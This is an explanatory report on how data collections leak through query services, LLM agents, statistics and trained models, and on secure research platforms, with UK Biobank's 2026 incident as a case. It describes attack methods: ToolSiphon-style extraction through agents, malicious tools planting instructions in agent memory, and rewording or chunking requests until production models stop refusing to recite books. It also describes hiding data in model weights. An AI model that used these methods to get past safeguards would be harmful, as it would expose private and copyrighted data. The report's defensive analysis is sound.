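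Fixed functions also cannot answer questions nobody foresaw. A historian might want to know whether copyists in one region dated their manuscripts differently from those in another. The answer may be a single percentage that would reveal almost nothing about individual records, but if no function compares date formats, the server will reject the request. The data holder can review rejected requests and add functions for the common ones. For unusual questions, which may never come up again, a member of staff would have to run the query by hand, or the historian would need access to a secure research platform.

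## Rebuilding a collection from many permitted answers

An intermediary server stops clients from accessing the database directly, but every useful answer it returns still contains some of the data. A client can save these answers and combine them into a copy of the database. This takes fewer answers when each one contains more records and repeats fewer from earlier answers.

### How answers add up

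Suppose a collection has 10,000 records and each answer contains five of them, chosen at random. The first few answers are almost entirely new to the extractor, but repeats become more common as its copy grows. If the collection has *N* records and each answer contains *b*, one answer misses a particular record with probability 1 − *b*/*N*. After *m* answers, the expected coverage is therefore:

coverage = 1 − (1 − *b*/*N*)^*m*

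The table compares this with an extractor that never receives the same record twice.

| Coverage | Queries without repeats | Queries with random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 210 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| 75% | 1,500 | 2,800 |
| 95% | 1,900 | 6,000 |
| All 10,000 records | 2,000 | 19,600 |

The last few records take the most queries to collect. When only one is missing, each answer has a 1 in 2,000 chance of containing it, so finding it takes about 2,000 queries on average.

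The earlier formula for copying time assumed no repeats. With random answers, the 1,000 identities that could copy the example database in 10 days would need about 167 days, but they could still copy a tenth of it in about a day. Random repetition therefore protects a collection that is valuable because it is complete, such as a directory, much better than one that an extractor wants as training data.

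Real search functions rank records rather than choosing them at random, so popular records keep coming back, and a record that always ranks sixth never appears if the server shows only five. A careless extractor will therefore do worse than the formula predicts, but it is possible to do better than predicted by asking narrow questions that hardly overlap, such as one composer and one year at a time. If the server also lets clients page through the results, 2,000 queries are enough for all 10,000 records. The data holder can remove paging, but someone who legitimately needs all 340 Schubert manuscripts in Vienna would also have to ask dozens of narrow questions.

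### Copying through an agent's answers

An extractor has less control when it must go through an agent, which decides which tool to call, shortens the question into a few search terms and rewrites the results. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an extractor could still rebuild the collection behind one of the agent's tools.

The attacker sees only the agent's final answers and knows roughly what the target tool is for. In the easier version of the test, the attacker also has short descriptions of the agent's other tools, while in the harder version it has to guess what they do. The attacker can't break into the database or read anything its account isn't allowed to see.

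Zang and colleagues gave each agent ten tools and tested three types of target. One retrieves texts similar in meaning to the question, another looks up approximate matches in a database, and the third is a search engine that ranks texts by the words they contain. They used two datasets for each type, including medical consultations, marketing emails and Chinese laws. Each dataset had 200 records, and the attacker could ask 200 questions.

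The attack, called ToolSiphon, sends ordinary-looking questions about the tool's subject and uses details from earlier answers to reach new records. It recovered 74.3% of the records on average in the easier version and 66.3% in the harder one. The best of the six other methods recovered 47.0% and 42.2%. A record counted as recovered only if a language model judged that the copy described the same record and preserved its core information. Human experts checked 400 of these judgements and found few mistakes.

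Zang and colleagues tested whether heavy ordinary use would have the same effect by sending other sets of questions to the tool with the medical consultations. Questions that a language model wrote to imitate normal users covered 21% of the records after 200 questions and 33% after 1,000. Questions from a medical exam covered 41% and 53%, while ToolSiphon covered 82% after 200. If each answer had contained one random record, 200 questions would have covered 63%, so the ordinary questions seem to have retrieved the same records repeatedly. A budget on distinct records should therefore interrupt ordinary users less than a budget on questions.

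The collections were very small, and the attacker could ask one question per record. When Zang and colleagues enlarged the collection without allowing more questions, the results stayed steady up to 500 records, then gradually fell as the collection grew to 1,000. If coverage stayed near 74% at 500 records, each question yielded almost two records. At two records per question, copying the example database would take 5 million questions. One account asking 200 questions a day would need 68 years, but 1,000 accounts would need 25 days. Nobody has shown that the method can extract records at that rate from a collection of millions.

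Most of the defences reduced the copying without stopping it:

- A filter that blocked words such as "copy" and "repeat" lowered coverage of the medical records from 82% to 77%, and of the marketing emails from 59% to 58%.
- An instruction telling the agent to reject attempts at extraction lowered coverage to 58% for the medical records and 42% for the emails. For the Chinese laws, it fell from 74% to 63%.
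- A language model that judged the intention behind each question gave more protection than the word filter, but it also let some extraction through.
- A filter that compared answers with the stored text missed paraphrases and facts spread over several answers.
- Random changes to the retrieved text reduced extraction, but this works only for tools that retrieve by meaning, and it can make legitimate answers worse.

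The first three defences examine one question at a time, but ToolSiphon's copying is visible only across the whole series of questions, so detecting it is a task for monitoring. More restrictive query forms helped a little, reducing coverage by about 7 percentage points when the tool required five separate inputs or strict types of value.

Permissions set a firmer limit on what an attacker can copy. In a further test, the attack could not recover records above the attacker's access level, though it still worked within that level. However, Zang and colleagues examined the code of 735 official add-ons for Dify, a platform for building agents, and found that 560 had no rules restricting particular users or records. The databases behind those add-ons may have their own rules, so they are not necessarily all open to copying.

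### A ceiling on tool calls

Agent software often stops after a set number of tool calls, typically 5 to 20 per user request, according to Gao, Chen and colleagues' *Isolated but Exposed* (2026). They studied an attacker who runs one of an agent's tools and wants the private records in the agent's memory of its user. The attacker can ask questions only when the user makes a request that leads the agent to the malicious tool.

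The memory contained 200 records of medical consultations. The attacker had 14% of them after one such request, 25% after five and 47% after 20. The first request yielded 28 records, the next four about five or six each, and the following 15 about three each, so the attacker gained less from each request as its copy grew. In a separate test where all 200 requests led to the malicious tool, the attacker recovered 80% of the records.

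These figures overstate what one request can yield, because the attack could continue while the user asked unrelated questions in the same conversation. In another test, the attack left instructions in the agent's long-term memory. The attacker then obtained 76.5% of the records after one request to the malicious tool and 200 everyday questions in new conversations. The ceiling slowed the copying during each request but didn't limit the total number of records copied.

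When Gao and colleagues raised the number of records in each result from two to six, recovery in the test with 200 requests also rose, from about 60% to 90.5%. With three records per result, recovery was 80%. Instructing the agent not to send out private data cut this to 32.5%, while a filter that removed suspicious instructions from the tools' replies cut it to 54%.

For a data holder, the product of the two limits, calls per question and records per call, determines how much data each question can expose. If an agent may make 20 calls per question and each returns 100 records, 5,000 questions are enough to copy the 10 million records in the example database. At five records per call, it takes 100,000 questions. However, whoever runs the agent controls the ceiling on calls, as with RATION's thresholds, so an extractor that runs its own agent can remove it.

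### Rebuilding records from statistics

A data holder can release much less by answering only with counts and averages, but these can still reveal individual records. Suppose a hospital lets researchers count its patients. If 412 patients have diabetes, and 411 patients other than Anna Weber have it, then she has diabetes. The hospital could refuse such an obvious pair of questions, but hundreds of overlapping counts can contain the same information in a form that is much harder to recognise.

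The hospital could instead add a random error to each count. In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) showed how large the errors have to be to protect the records. They treated a database as a list of *n* zeros and ones, which could record whether each patient has diabetes. Each query selects some of the patients, and the server returns the number of ones among them with some error. They proved that if the errors are much smaller than the square root of *n*, an attacker can work out nearly the whole list. *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012) puts the number of random queries needed at around *n* log *n*, ignoring a constant factor.

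The attacker treats each answer as an equation and has a computer search for a list that fits them all. A list that is wrong about many patients will give the wrong count for some of the randomly chosen groups, typically by an amount comparable to the square root of *n*. Small errors in the server's answers can't account for a discrepancy that large, so the computer can rule the list out.

With 10,000 patients, the square root is 100. An error of that size hardly matters in a count of 5,000, but it makes a count of 40 meaningless. An attacker with no limit on queries or computing power could overcome even larger errors. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) concludes that the errors must grow with the number of answers, unless the data holder limits that number.

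Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, used such an attack against Diffix, a commercial system that stands between analysts and a database. Diffix added random errors to its counts but allowed unlimited queries. The database contained 827 real loans from a Czech bank, and its owner had invited researchers to attack it. Cohen and Nissim selected four groups of 73 to 142 loans and asked 3,500 questions about each group. The errors had a standard deviation of 4, so most counts were wrong by a few loans, but the attack still correctly identified which loans in each group had a particular status.

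The attack used a lot of questions to recover one yes-or-no field, with 48 per loan in the smallest group, although Cohen and Nissim thought they had asked more than necessary. In a simulation with 100 records and errors of the same size, 1,150 questions gave 95% accuracy and 2,050 gave 99%. Rebuilding a whole record with many fields would take much longer. The attackers also knew the customers' identification numbers beforehand, though a simulation suggested that they could have found most of these through counts. The makers of Diffix said they had fixed the weakness.

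*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) cautions that the theory doesn't mean every database can be uniquely reconstructed, since many different databases may produce the same statistics. This objection is fair when an agency publishes a few fixed tables, but it is less reassuring when a server answers new questions, because the attacker can choose further questions to tell the remaining possible databases apart.

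### Differential privacy

*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* recounts how Dinur and Nissim's result led directly to the definition of differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006. The definition requires a system to give each possible answer with almost the same probability whether or not the database contains any particular person's record.

The number epsilon (ε) states how close the probabilities must be. Take any two databases that differ in one record, and any set of possible answers. The system satisfies the definition if:

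probability with one database ≤ e^ε × probability with the other

A smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε is 0.1, one person's record can raise the probability of an answer by at most 10.5%, while an ε of 1 allows the record to multiply that probability by up to 2.7.

For a count, the server can meet this requirement by adding a random error drawn from a Laplace distribution, which makes small errors more likely than large ones. Adding or removing one person changes a count by at most one, and an average error of 1/ε is enough to hide that change. At an ε of 0.1, the hospital's count of 412 would be off by about 10 on average.

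Each further answer reveals a little more. If one answer multiplies the probability by up to e^ε₁ and a second by up to e^ε₂, together they multiply it by up to e^(ε₁ + ε₂). Because the values of ε add up, the data holder can set a limit on their total, called a privacy budget. The table shows what happens if the hospital divides a budget of 1 equally among its answers.

| Counts answered | ε for each | Average error |
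|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

In a hospital with 10,000 patients, the last row is useless. A more elaborate calculation, which allows a tiny chance that the guarantee fails, reduces the average error for 10,000 counts to several hundred, but that is still too much for studying a rare disease. Once the server has used up the budget, it has to stop answering new questions about the same data. It can still repeat old answers without using more of the budget if it saved them with their errors, because a repeated answer reveals nothing new.

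The budget also has to cover all users together. If the hospital gave each of 100 researchers a budget of 1, they could combine their answers for a total of 100, and the guarantee would then offer almost no protection. But one researcher can use up a shared budget and leave nothing for the others, as an extractor can under a cap on all outgoing data.

Differential privacy suits counts and averages because they barely depend on any one record. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, describe the aim as learning about the population while protecting the individuals in it. A lookup service, by contrast, is meant to reveal individual records. When a student asks where a particular manuscript is, the answer should depend entirely on that manuscript's record. With an ε of 1, the server could be at most 2.7 times as likely to answer "Vienna"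 when the record lists Vienna as when there is no record. If it answered correctly 90% of the time, it would also have to answer "Vienna" at least 33% of the time for a manuscript that wasn't in the catalogue.

Differential privacy's guarantee also concerns individual records, whereas many data holders want to protect the whole collection. A rival could still reproduce a market researcher's averages from differentially private answers. With virus measurements, the dangerous information might be a general relationship between mutations and behaviour, which differential privacy is designed to let an analyst learn. The data holder could use differential privacy for a separate statistics service and limit how many distinct records a user can retrieve from the lookup service.

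### Training text stored in models

A collection can also leak through an AI model trained on it. A model sometimes memorises a passage from its training text, meaning it assigns a very high probability to that exact sequence of words. Someone can then recover the passage by querying the model instead of the original database. The usual test, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), is to give the model 50 tokens of its training text and check whether it continues with the next 50.

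Carlini and colleagues first showed in 2021 that language models could repeat training text in this way. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues extracted text from ChatGPT by telling it to repeat a single word forever. The longest passage they recovered was a little over 4,000 characters.

More recent tests have recovered whole books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue the text exactly, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied immediately. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers first had to try many altered versions of the request until the model stopped refusing. The table gives the results for the first *Harry Potter* book. The costs cover only the requests to continue.

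| Model | Altered requests tried first | Requests to continue | Cost | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | $119.97 | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 171 | $2.44 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 52 | $8.16 | 70.3% |

Ahmed and colleagues counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly. As a check, they tried a novel published after the models' training, and none of the models could continue it. The table isn't a fair ranking of the models, because the settings differed between them and it reports the most successful runs. Most of the other runs recovered no more than 10% of a book, even though the researchers had mainly chosen books that another model was known to have memorised. The developers have since released newer models, and these figures may be too high or too low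 for them.

The safeguards helped mostly by increasing the number of requests needed. GPT-4.1 refused to go beyond the first chapter, but sometimes answered the same request later. Gemini's filter against reciting copyrighted text sometimes returned an empty reply, so the researchers changed their settings to avoid it. Claude stopped refusing when they asked for at most 250 tokens at a time instead of 1,000. A filter that looks for long copied passages can therefore miss a book extracted in short pieces.

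Ordinary rate limits would hardly have interfered. Even 480 requests is far fewer than Anthropic's lowest standard tier for Claude Opus 5.5 now allows per minute. A query budget low enough to stop 52 requests would also cut off many people partway through a normal day's work. Counting how much of one source a customer has received across all replies would work better, although the developer would need a copy of the source to compare the replies with.

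Customers can also weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own examples). Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned three models to expand plot summaries into full text. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced no passage longer than 26 words from 81 test books. After training on Haruki Murakami's novels, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books by other authors, and the longest single passage exceeded 460 words.

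The high percentages count every matching run of at least five words. Across the tests on other authors' books, more than three quarters of the matching words were in runs of only five to nine words. But some results were much stronger, such as GPT-4o reproducing 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words. Output filters lowered some of Gemini's scores, but Liu and colleagues don't report by how much.

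This method also needs far more queries. The researchers divided each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and generated 100 answers for each excerpt, or roughly 20,000 answers for an 80,000-word novel. They also wrote the summaries from the books, so someone without the book would have to find a detailed summary of every passage elsewhere.

Fine-tuning seems to uncover text that the model already contains. Liu and colleagues recovered very little when they fine-tuned models on synthetic stories instead of novels. They also tested the published versions of Llama 3.1 405B from before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. The earlier version reproduced large parts of the books, while the assistant reproduced almost none. Fine-tuning the assistant restored most of the copying, which means that training it to refuse had hidden the text without removing it.

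An ordinary database record is probably harder to recover from a model than a famous novel is. Models memorise more when they are larger and when text is repeated in the training data, and a manuscript's catalogue entry may appear only once. Even so, a data holder can't rely on its query budget after a developer has trained a model on the collection, because requests to the model never reach the data holder's server.

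## Keeping the data in place: secure research platforms and tiers of access

Unlike a lookup service, which has to hand over records, a secure research platform keeps them on the data holder's own computers. Approved users analyse the records there and take away only results that have passed an output check. This suits the historian's question about date formats, which requires every record but has a short answer. It would be far too slow for a student who wants to locate a single manuscript, since she would have to apply for permission and then wait for someone to check the answer.

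### From application to audit

Many British holders of health data organise their platforms around the Five Safes, a framework that the Office for National Statistics first developed, according to BioNews' *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations*. They consider the data, the people, the project, the setting and the outputs separately, so that a failure in one doesn't expose everything.

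Suppose a biologist wants to use the collection of 10 million virus measurements to find out which variants a new vaccine would still protect against. She applies to the data holder, stating her question, her colleagues' names and the fields she needs. Our Future Health, a British health study, explains in *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe* that an independent board reviews every project and approves only research in the public good. The holder can then prepare a version of the data without the fields the project doesn't need. If the records concern people, it also removes names and other identifying details.

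Next, the data holder checks who the researcher is. Our Future Health reviews the researcher, her organisation and the country they are based in. Genomics England, which holds the genomes of NHS patients who agreed to take part in research, admits only approved people from approved institutions, according to Parallel Parliament's *Genomics*.

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that institutions do most of the vetting for AI tools used in biology, under a scheme modelled on the rules that require banks to verify their customers. A researcher applies through her university, which confirms her identity and role and vouches for her purpose. A university can also sponsor an independent researcher. The tool's operator keeps a list of trusted institutions, and an institution that repeatedly vouches for people who break the rules can lose access for all its staff. This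 saves the operator from investigating thousands of applicants, but the check happens when the researcher applies and can't show who is using her account six months later.

Once approved, she logs in to a workspace, a remote computer that holds the data and the software to analyse it. She sees its screen on her own computer but can't copy files across. The workspace has no open connection to the internet, because any program running in it could otherwise send the records out. If an AI agent works in the workspace but its language model runs on the developer's servers, every record the agent reads leaves the platform in a request to the model. The data holder therefore has to run the model inside the platform or keep the agent away from individual records.

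Data can also be copied from the screen. At 50 records a screen, the collection fills 200,000 screens. Nobody would photograph them all by hand, but a program on the biologist's own computer that scrolled and recorded one screen a second would finish in a little over two days. Most statistical work doesn't require looking at individual records, so the platform can prevent this by limiting how many a user may display.

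When a researcher has a result, she submits the file to a holding area, often called an airlock. A person or a program then checks it for individual records and for counts small enough to identify people. A typical rule might reject any table with a group of fewer than 10 people. The checker also has to compare the file with earlier ones, because the difference between two harmless counts can reveal a person.

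If 20,000 researchers each submitted one file a week and each file took 15 minutes to check by hand, the checks would require 133 full-time staff. Researchers who use agents to run hundreds of analyses may submit far more than one file a week.

Finally, the platform records who logged in, what they ran and what they took out, so the holder can investigate later. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argue that holders have relied too much on approving people beforehand and should keep supervising them afterwards. They developed the argument from an incident at UK Biobank, which had almost all of these steps but not the output check.

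### UK Biobank

UK Biobank is a charity that collects genetic and health data from about 500,000 volunteers and shares it with researchers worldwide. Its oversight committee published an account of the incident in June 2026 (UK Biobank, 2026). According to that account, when researchers first gained access in 2012, they downloaded the data to their own computers and signed an agreement to delete it when their project ended. UK Biobank opened an online research platform in 2021. Researchers had to use the platform to work with whole genomes, but they could still download most other data.

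In July 2024 UK Biobank announced that new projects would have to work on the platform, with few exceptions. By the end of August it had marked its data files in thousands of existing workspaces as non-downloadable. Projects that had already downloaded data could keep using it until the end of their three-year approval.

The block applied to the files that UK Biobank supplied, but researchers still had to download their results, and nobody checked what a results file contained. A user could open a supplied file, alter it, save it under a new name and download it as a result. The rules forbade this and researchers received training on them, but no software enforced them. UK Biobank knew of this gap and was already arranging to buy an automated output check. In 2025 it had agreed with the government and NHS England to keep family doctors' records off the platform until such checks were in place.

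On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank by email that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank. Most offered help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three seemed to offer participants' records. In *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* on 23 April, Murray (2026) reported that at least one of the three datasets appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers. It didn't include names, addresses or telephone numbers. Alibaba removed the listings and believed nobody had bought anything from them. At the government's request, UK Biobank suspended its research platform for everyone that day.

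UK Biobank traced the data to particular projects by comparing it with its internal records. In one case a screenshot was enough, because it showed coded participant numbers that UK Biobank could match to those it had given to one hospital's project. The institutions then gave their explanations:

- At the Second Xiangya Hospital, a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project used a colleague's login, exported the data and listed it for sale.
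- At Tongji Hospital, a temporary employee who wasn't registered either did the same through a registered researcher's account.
- The remaining listing showed participant numbers from a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the dataset behind it came from a project at another hospital. In June nobody had explained how the two came together.

The oversight committee found that external hacking played no part in these events, although some reports describe them as an attack (SC Media refers to "an April attack" on the platform). UK Biobank's press team asked news outlets that had written "hacked" to correct their articles. According to the hospitals, the two people whose actions they explained worked at approved institutions and used an export function that the platform offered to every user. The downloads were still not legitimate, because neither person had permission to use the platform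 and UK Biobank's agreement with the institutions prohibited the exports. The committee cautions that it relied heavily on the institutions' own accounts and had little opportunity to verify them. No AI system is known to have carried out the extraction, though an agent with the same login could have used the same export function.

The three listings don't show how much data left the platform in total. medConfidential's *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again* criticises the committee for publishing its report without an analysis of how many people had used the download function, and for what data. UK Biobank had obtained logs going back to mid-2024 and started reviewing them, but warned that they might be incomplete.

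### Recall and reopening

A platform can't protect data that researchers downloaded before it opened. The committee recommended removing as many of these copies as possible by requiring projects to confirm that they had deleted them and by auditing some projects. Moran (2026), in *UK Biobank seeks to recall downloads after health data breach*, reported the plan the day after the committee published it. Auditors can find a copy on a university's server but not one that a researcher has passed on to a stranger.

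Researchers had also been releasing data by accident. Journals and funders increasingly ask them to publish the code behind their results, and some researchers posted data files on GitHub along with their code. Geekweek's *Alarm wokół UK Biobank. Badacze mogli przypadkowo publikować wrażliwe dane zdrowotne* reports that the *Guardian* found one such file with hospital diagnoses and their dates for more than 400,000 people. UK Biobank sent about 80 legal requests for removal in the second half of 2025.

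With a volunteer's consent, the journalists looked for that person's record and found a match using only the month and year of birth and details of a major operation. UK Biobank says it knows of no participant who has been identified without their own help. That can be true despite the journalists' match, because outsiders seldom have a reason to look for a particular person and publish the result. But the test shows that removing names gives limited protection once somebody has the whole file.

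UK Biobank first told researchers that the platform would return in early May. It then planned a phased reopening from September, as BioNews reported. On 22 October its chief executive, Rory Collins, wrote that an independent security company had confirmed the platform met its security requirements, but that UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control national health data. The Chinese news outlet Caixin (2026) reported this on 13 November. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), which announces a users' meeting on 16 December, refers to a "staged reopening", so some researchers may have regained access by then.

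The closure shows how much fixing a problem late can disrupt legitimate users' work. More than 20,000 researchers lost access, and the platform stopped analyses already running. Some researchers told UK Biobank that they had missed thesis deadlines or might miss milestones in their funding agreements. An output check would have delayed each result, perhaps by days, but the lack of one led to a closure that stopped all work on the platform for over six months.

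Staff will check outgoing files by hand when the platform reopens. The committee expected automated checks to follow in early 2027, while UK Biobank elsewhere gives a date around the end of 2026. Users will also need a second proof of identity to log in, and the platform will log them out after 15 minutes of inactivity. These login measures help against stolen passwords and unattended computers, but not much against a user who lends a colleague an account and passes on the second code. The output check is more important because it applies to whoever is using the account.

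PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean* mentions another measure, a limit on the size of exported files. This would stop someone from exporting whole genomes, but not small tables. A participant number and one diagnosis take up about 20 bytes, so a list for all 500,000 volunteers would be about 10 MB, no larger than many scientific figures. Someone who exported one such list a week would have about 50 in a year. The data holder can limit this by capping the total size of all the files a project exports, as with a query budget.

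On 2 July the government issued wider guidance, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026). It sets out how the department expects government-funded holders of human genomic data to decide who gets access and how those people should use the data. It also lists issues to consider when an application comes from outside the UK. According to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), the guidance relies on secure data environments (the government's term for secure research platforms), controls on international access, and security measures based on the Five Safes. The guidance makes these platforms the expected way to provide human genomes, but it doesn't cover data on viruses.

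### Which biological data to restrict

Health data needs protection because it describes people. Data on pathogens (disease-causing organisms) can be dangerous because of what an AI model might learn from it, as with the virus measurements. Most biological data carries no such risk, so the main dispute is over how much biological data to restrict.

In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) propose that governments, research funders and other organisations limit access to a narrow set of pathogen data that poses particular risks of misuse with AI, and suit the restrictions to the data. They argue that almost all other data should stay open, because unrestricted access has generally served science and society well. They also want governments to reassess the restrictions regularly.

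A narrow rule is easier to apply to unpublished data. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, thinks withdrawing public data would probably be futile and could harm public health systems that depend on it. But scientists have yet to generate most of the data that future biological models will need. A funder that pays for a large new set of virus experiments can require the laboratory to put the results on a secure platform from the start. Yassif leaves open whether controls on data linked to human pathogens would be enough or would have to cover other biological data too.

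A narrow rule is harder to maintain when datasets can be combined. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, a memo for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), warns that records which carry little risk separately can identify people or reveal characteristics of a pathogen when combined. For example, one database might list virus variants by code number and another might give experimental results under the same numbers, and each holder could reasonably consider its own data harmless.

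Judd wants US agencies to make their biological data searchable together, which would make such combinations much easier. He therefore proposes that each agency keep its own data while a shared interface passes queries between them, and that researchers analyse sensitive data in place. The interface could then see that one person was requesting both halves of a risky combination. He suggests three classes of data:

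- Most data, including environmental samples and research data without personal identifiers, would be available to anyone who clicks to accept the terms of use.
- For data with a moderate risk, such as combined datasets that might identify people, the researcher would have to show that she belongs to an accredited research institution or a registered biotechnology company.
- Data with a specific privacy, biosecurity or commercial risk would have extra conditions. Identifiable human genomes would require privacy training and approval from an ethics board, while data on the most dangerous pathogens would require biosafety credentials and monitoring of use.

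The All of Us programme, which has enrolled more than 750,000 Americans, already restricts access to individual records. Researchers who want them must prove their affiliation, take ethics training and sign an agreement, and they can't download the data from the programme's workspace.

The weakness is in Judd's open class, because anyone could download two open datasets and combine them on their own computer, where the shared interface couldn't detect it. To control a combination, the holders have to restrict at least one of its parts, even if that part is harmless on its own, and they must recognise the danger before they publish both. This is a reason to restrict datasets somewhat more broadly than their individual contents would justify. It also makes regular reassessment more difficult, because holders can tighten a rule later but can't retrieve data already downloaded.

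### Tiers of access to biological AI tools

Restricting the data achieves little if anyone can download a model trained on it. If the code and data are published, a skilled user with enough computing power can train an equivalent model even when access to the original is restricted. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for NTI, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose four risk levels for such models and, at each level, distinguish people who may have the complete model from those who may only send it requests through an API.

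| Risk level and example | Who may have the complete model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low: predicts whether proteins interact | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low: trained on sequences from many forms of life, without laboratory validation | Identified, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium: designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | Identified users with a reason | Identified, legitimate users |
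| 4, high: trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | Identified users with a specific project | Identified users with a reason |

A model belongs at a higher level if it could help with misuse, particularly if it was trained on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms. Carter and Butchello present the levels as a starting point because nobody has yet established the best way to assess these risks.

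Higher levels of access require stricter checks on users. To count as identified and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or telephone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. A user who must also have a reason for access might speak to the operator by video or show an identity document, and would have to show some connection to science, such as publications. If access is for a specific project, the operator looks at funding documents or contacts someone else at the institution who knows the plans.

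Access to a model through an API can have looser conditions than downloading it because the operator keeps the model and can see how people use it. The operator can investigate an unusually large number of requests or refuse to produce designs related to a dangerous pathogen. Someone who has downloaded the complete model can remove its safeguards and pass it on. A data holder can treat its records the same way, by letting many people use them on a platform and giving copies to very few.

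Feldman and colleagues put more weight on who the user is than on what the tool produces. Software can compare a new design with known pathogens, but it can't reliably predict whether an unfamiliar one would be harmful. Their scheme includes such comparisons, but treats a match as a reason for a person to investigate. A design that resembles influenza makes sense from a vaccine researcher but is suspicious from someone who said she was studying mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy.

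The UK Biobank incident shows a risk in any scheme that relies on institutions to vouch for people. The hospitals had approved projects and had signed an agreement, yet people outside those projects got access to the data through colleagues' accounts. UK Biobank has since barred the hospitals, as Feldman and colleagues would recommend. That may make others more careful, but it doesn't bring the data back.

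### Objections from open science

Open data lets scientists check each other's work, combine results and answer questions the original researchers never considered. Restrictions can slow this work, and they don't affect everyone equally. Several experts whom Carter and Butchello interviewed warned that checks on whether applicants are legitimate favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, especially in Africa, Asia and Latin America. A small laboratory may have to give up on an application that a large university could employ someone to complete.

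Carter and Butchello respond that operators should accept different kinds of evidence and have a person, rather than an automatic test, make the decision. They also argue that open files aren't equally accessible to everyone, because using them takes expertise and powerful computers. A platform that supplies both can serve a small laboratory better than a free download. This argument is persuasive if someone else pays for the computing, so they ask funders to provide it at little or no cost. If users have to pay, the platform adds a barrier that a download doesn't have.

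Peer review is harder to accommodate. A reviewer may need the code, the training data and the weights to confirm that a model performs as its developers claim, and Carter and Butchello would count this as a legitimate reason for access. But the reviewer would have to identify herself to the operator, who might be the person whose work she is reviewing, so journals would probably need to arrange access that conceals her name from the developers.

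Feldman and colleagues expect little inconvenience, since most researchers would apply once through their university and then work without interruption. They add that people without an institution have little reason to use tools that could design a pandemic virus. This argument is more convincing for the most dangerous tools than for the thousands of ordinary ones. Bloomfield and colleagues' narrow restriction largely avoids the problem by leaving ordinary data unrestricted. But anyone who needs the restricted data still depends on the platform staying open, and UK Biobank's users lost access to theirs overnight.

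### When the output is a trained model

An output checker can read a table of averages and see whether it contains anyone's record, but a trained model is much harder to inspect. It may consist of 100 million numbers, none of which a person can interpret, and it can memorise parts of its training data, as language models do with books. A researcher who trains a model on a secure platform and then exports it may therefore take records out in its weights, even unintentionally.

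Some simple models contain training records in readable form. One common method classifies a new patient by finding the most similar patients in the training data, so the model file has to include all of that data. A checker can reject such files by type. Larger models store information in a form that nobody can read directly, and a checker may treat them as statistics. Lifebit, which sells research platforms, advertises an automated output check that releases model parameters, counts and other summaries but holds back individual records. If the check relies on that distinction alone, it will miss records stored in the parameters.

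A dishonest user can also hide data in the model file without the model memorising it. Suppose each of the 100 million numbers takes up 32 bits, so the file is 400 MB. She can replace the last eight bits of every number with data of her choice. This changes each number by at most about 0.003%, so the model would normally work as before, but the file now contains 100 MB of hidden data. That is enough for 50,000 records from the example database, or 40 five-character diagnosis codes for each of UK Biobank's 500,000 volunteers.

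The data holder can remove this hiding place by rounding every number to 16 bits before the file leaves. It can also limit the size of models, although that excludes large ones with a legitimate use. Rounding doesn't remove what a model learned in training, so the checker also has to test for memorised records. One test gives the model the beginning of a record and checks whether it completes the rest. Another compares how well the model predicts records from its training data with how well it predicts similar records it has never seen. If it does much better on the first group, it has probably retained details of individual records.

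A model that passes the tests may still contain records, because the checker can't try every possible question. The recipient can also keep training the model after taking it away. Liu and colleagues' experiments with novels showed that such training can bring back text that a model had stopped reproducing, so a test on the platform may underestimate what someone could recover later. Few output-checking teams can spare the specialist staff and computing time that the tests need.

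Differential privacy offers a stronger guarantee. During training, the software limits how much each record can change the weights and adds random errors to every change. This makes the model less accurate, especially for rare diseases, where few records contain the relevant pattern. Every further model trained on the same data uses more of the privacy budget. The data holder has to run the training itself, because a user who controls the software could switch off the random errors or hide data in the model afterwards.

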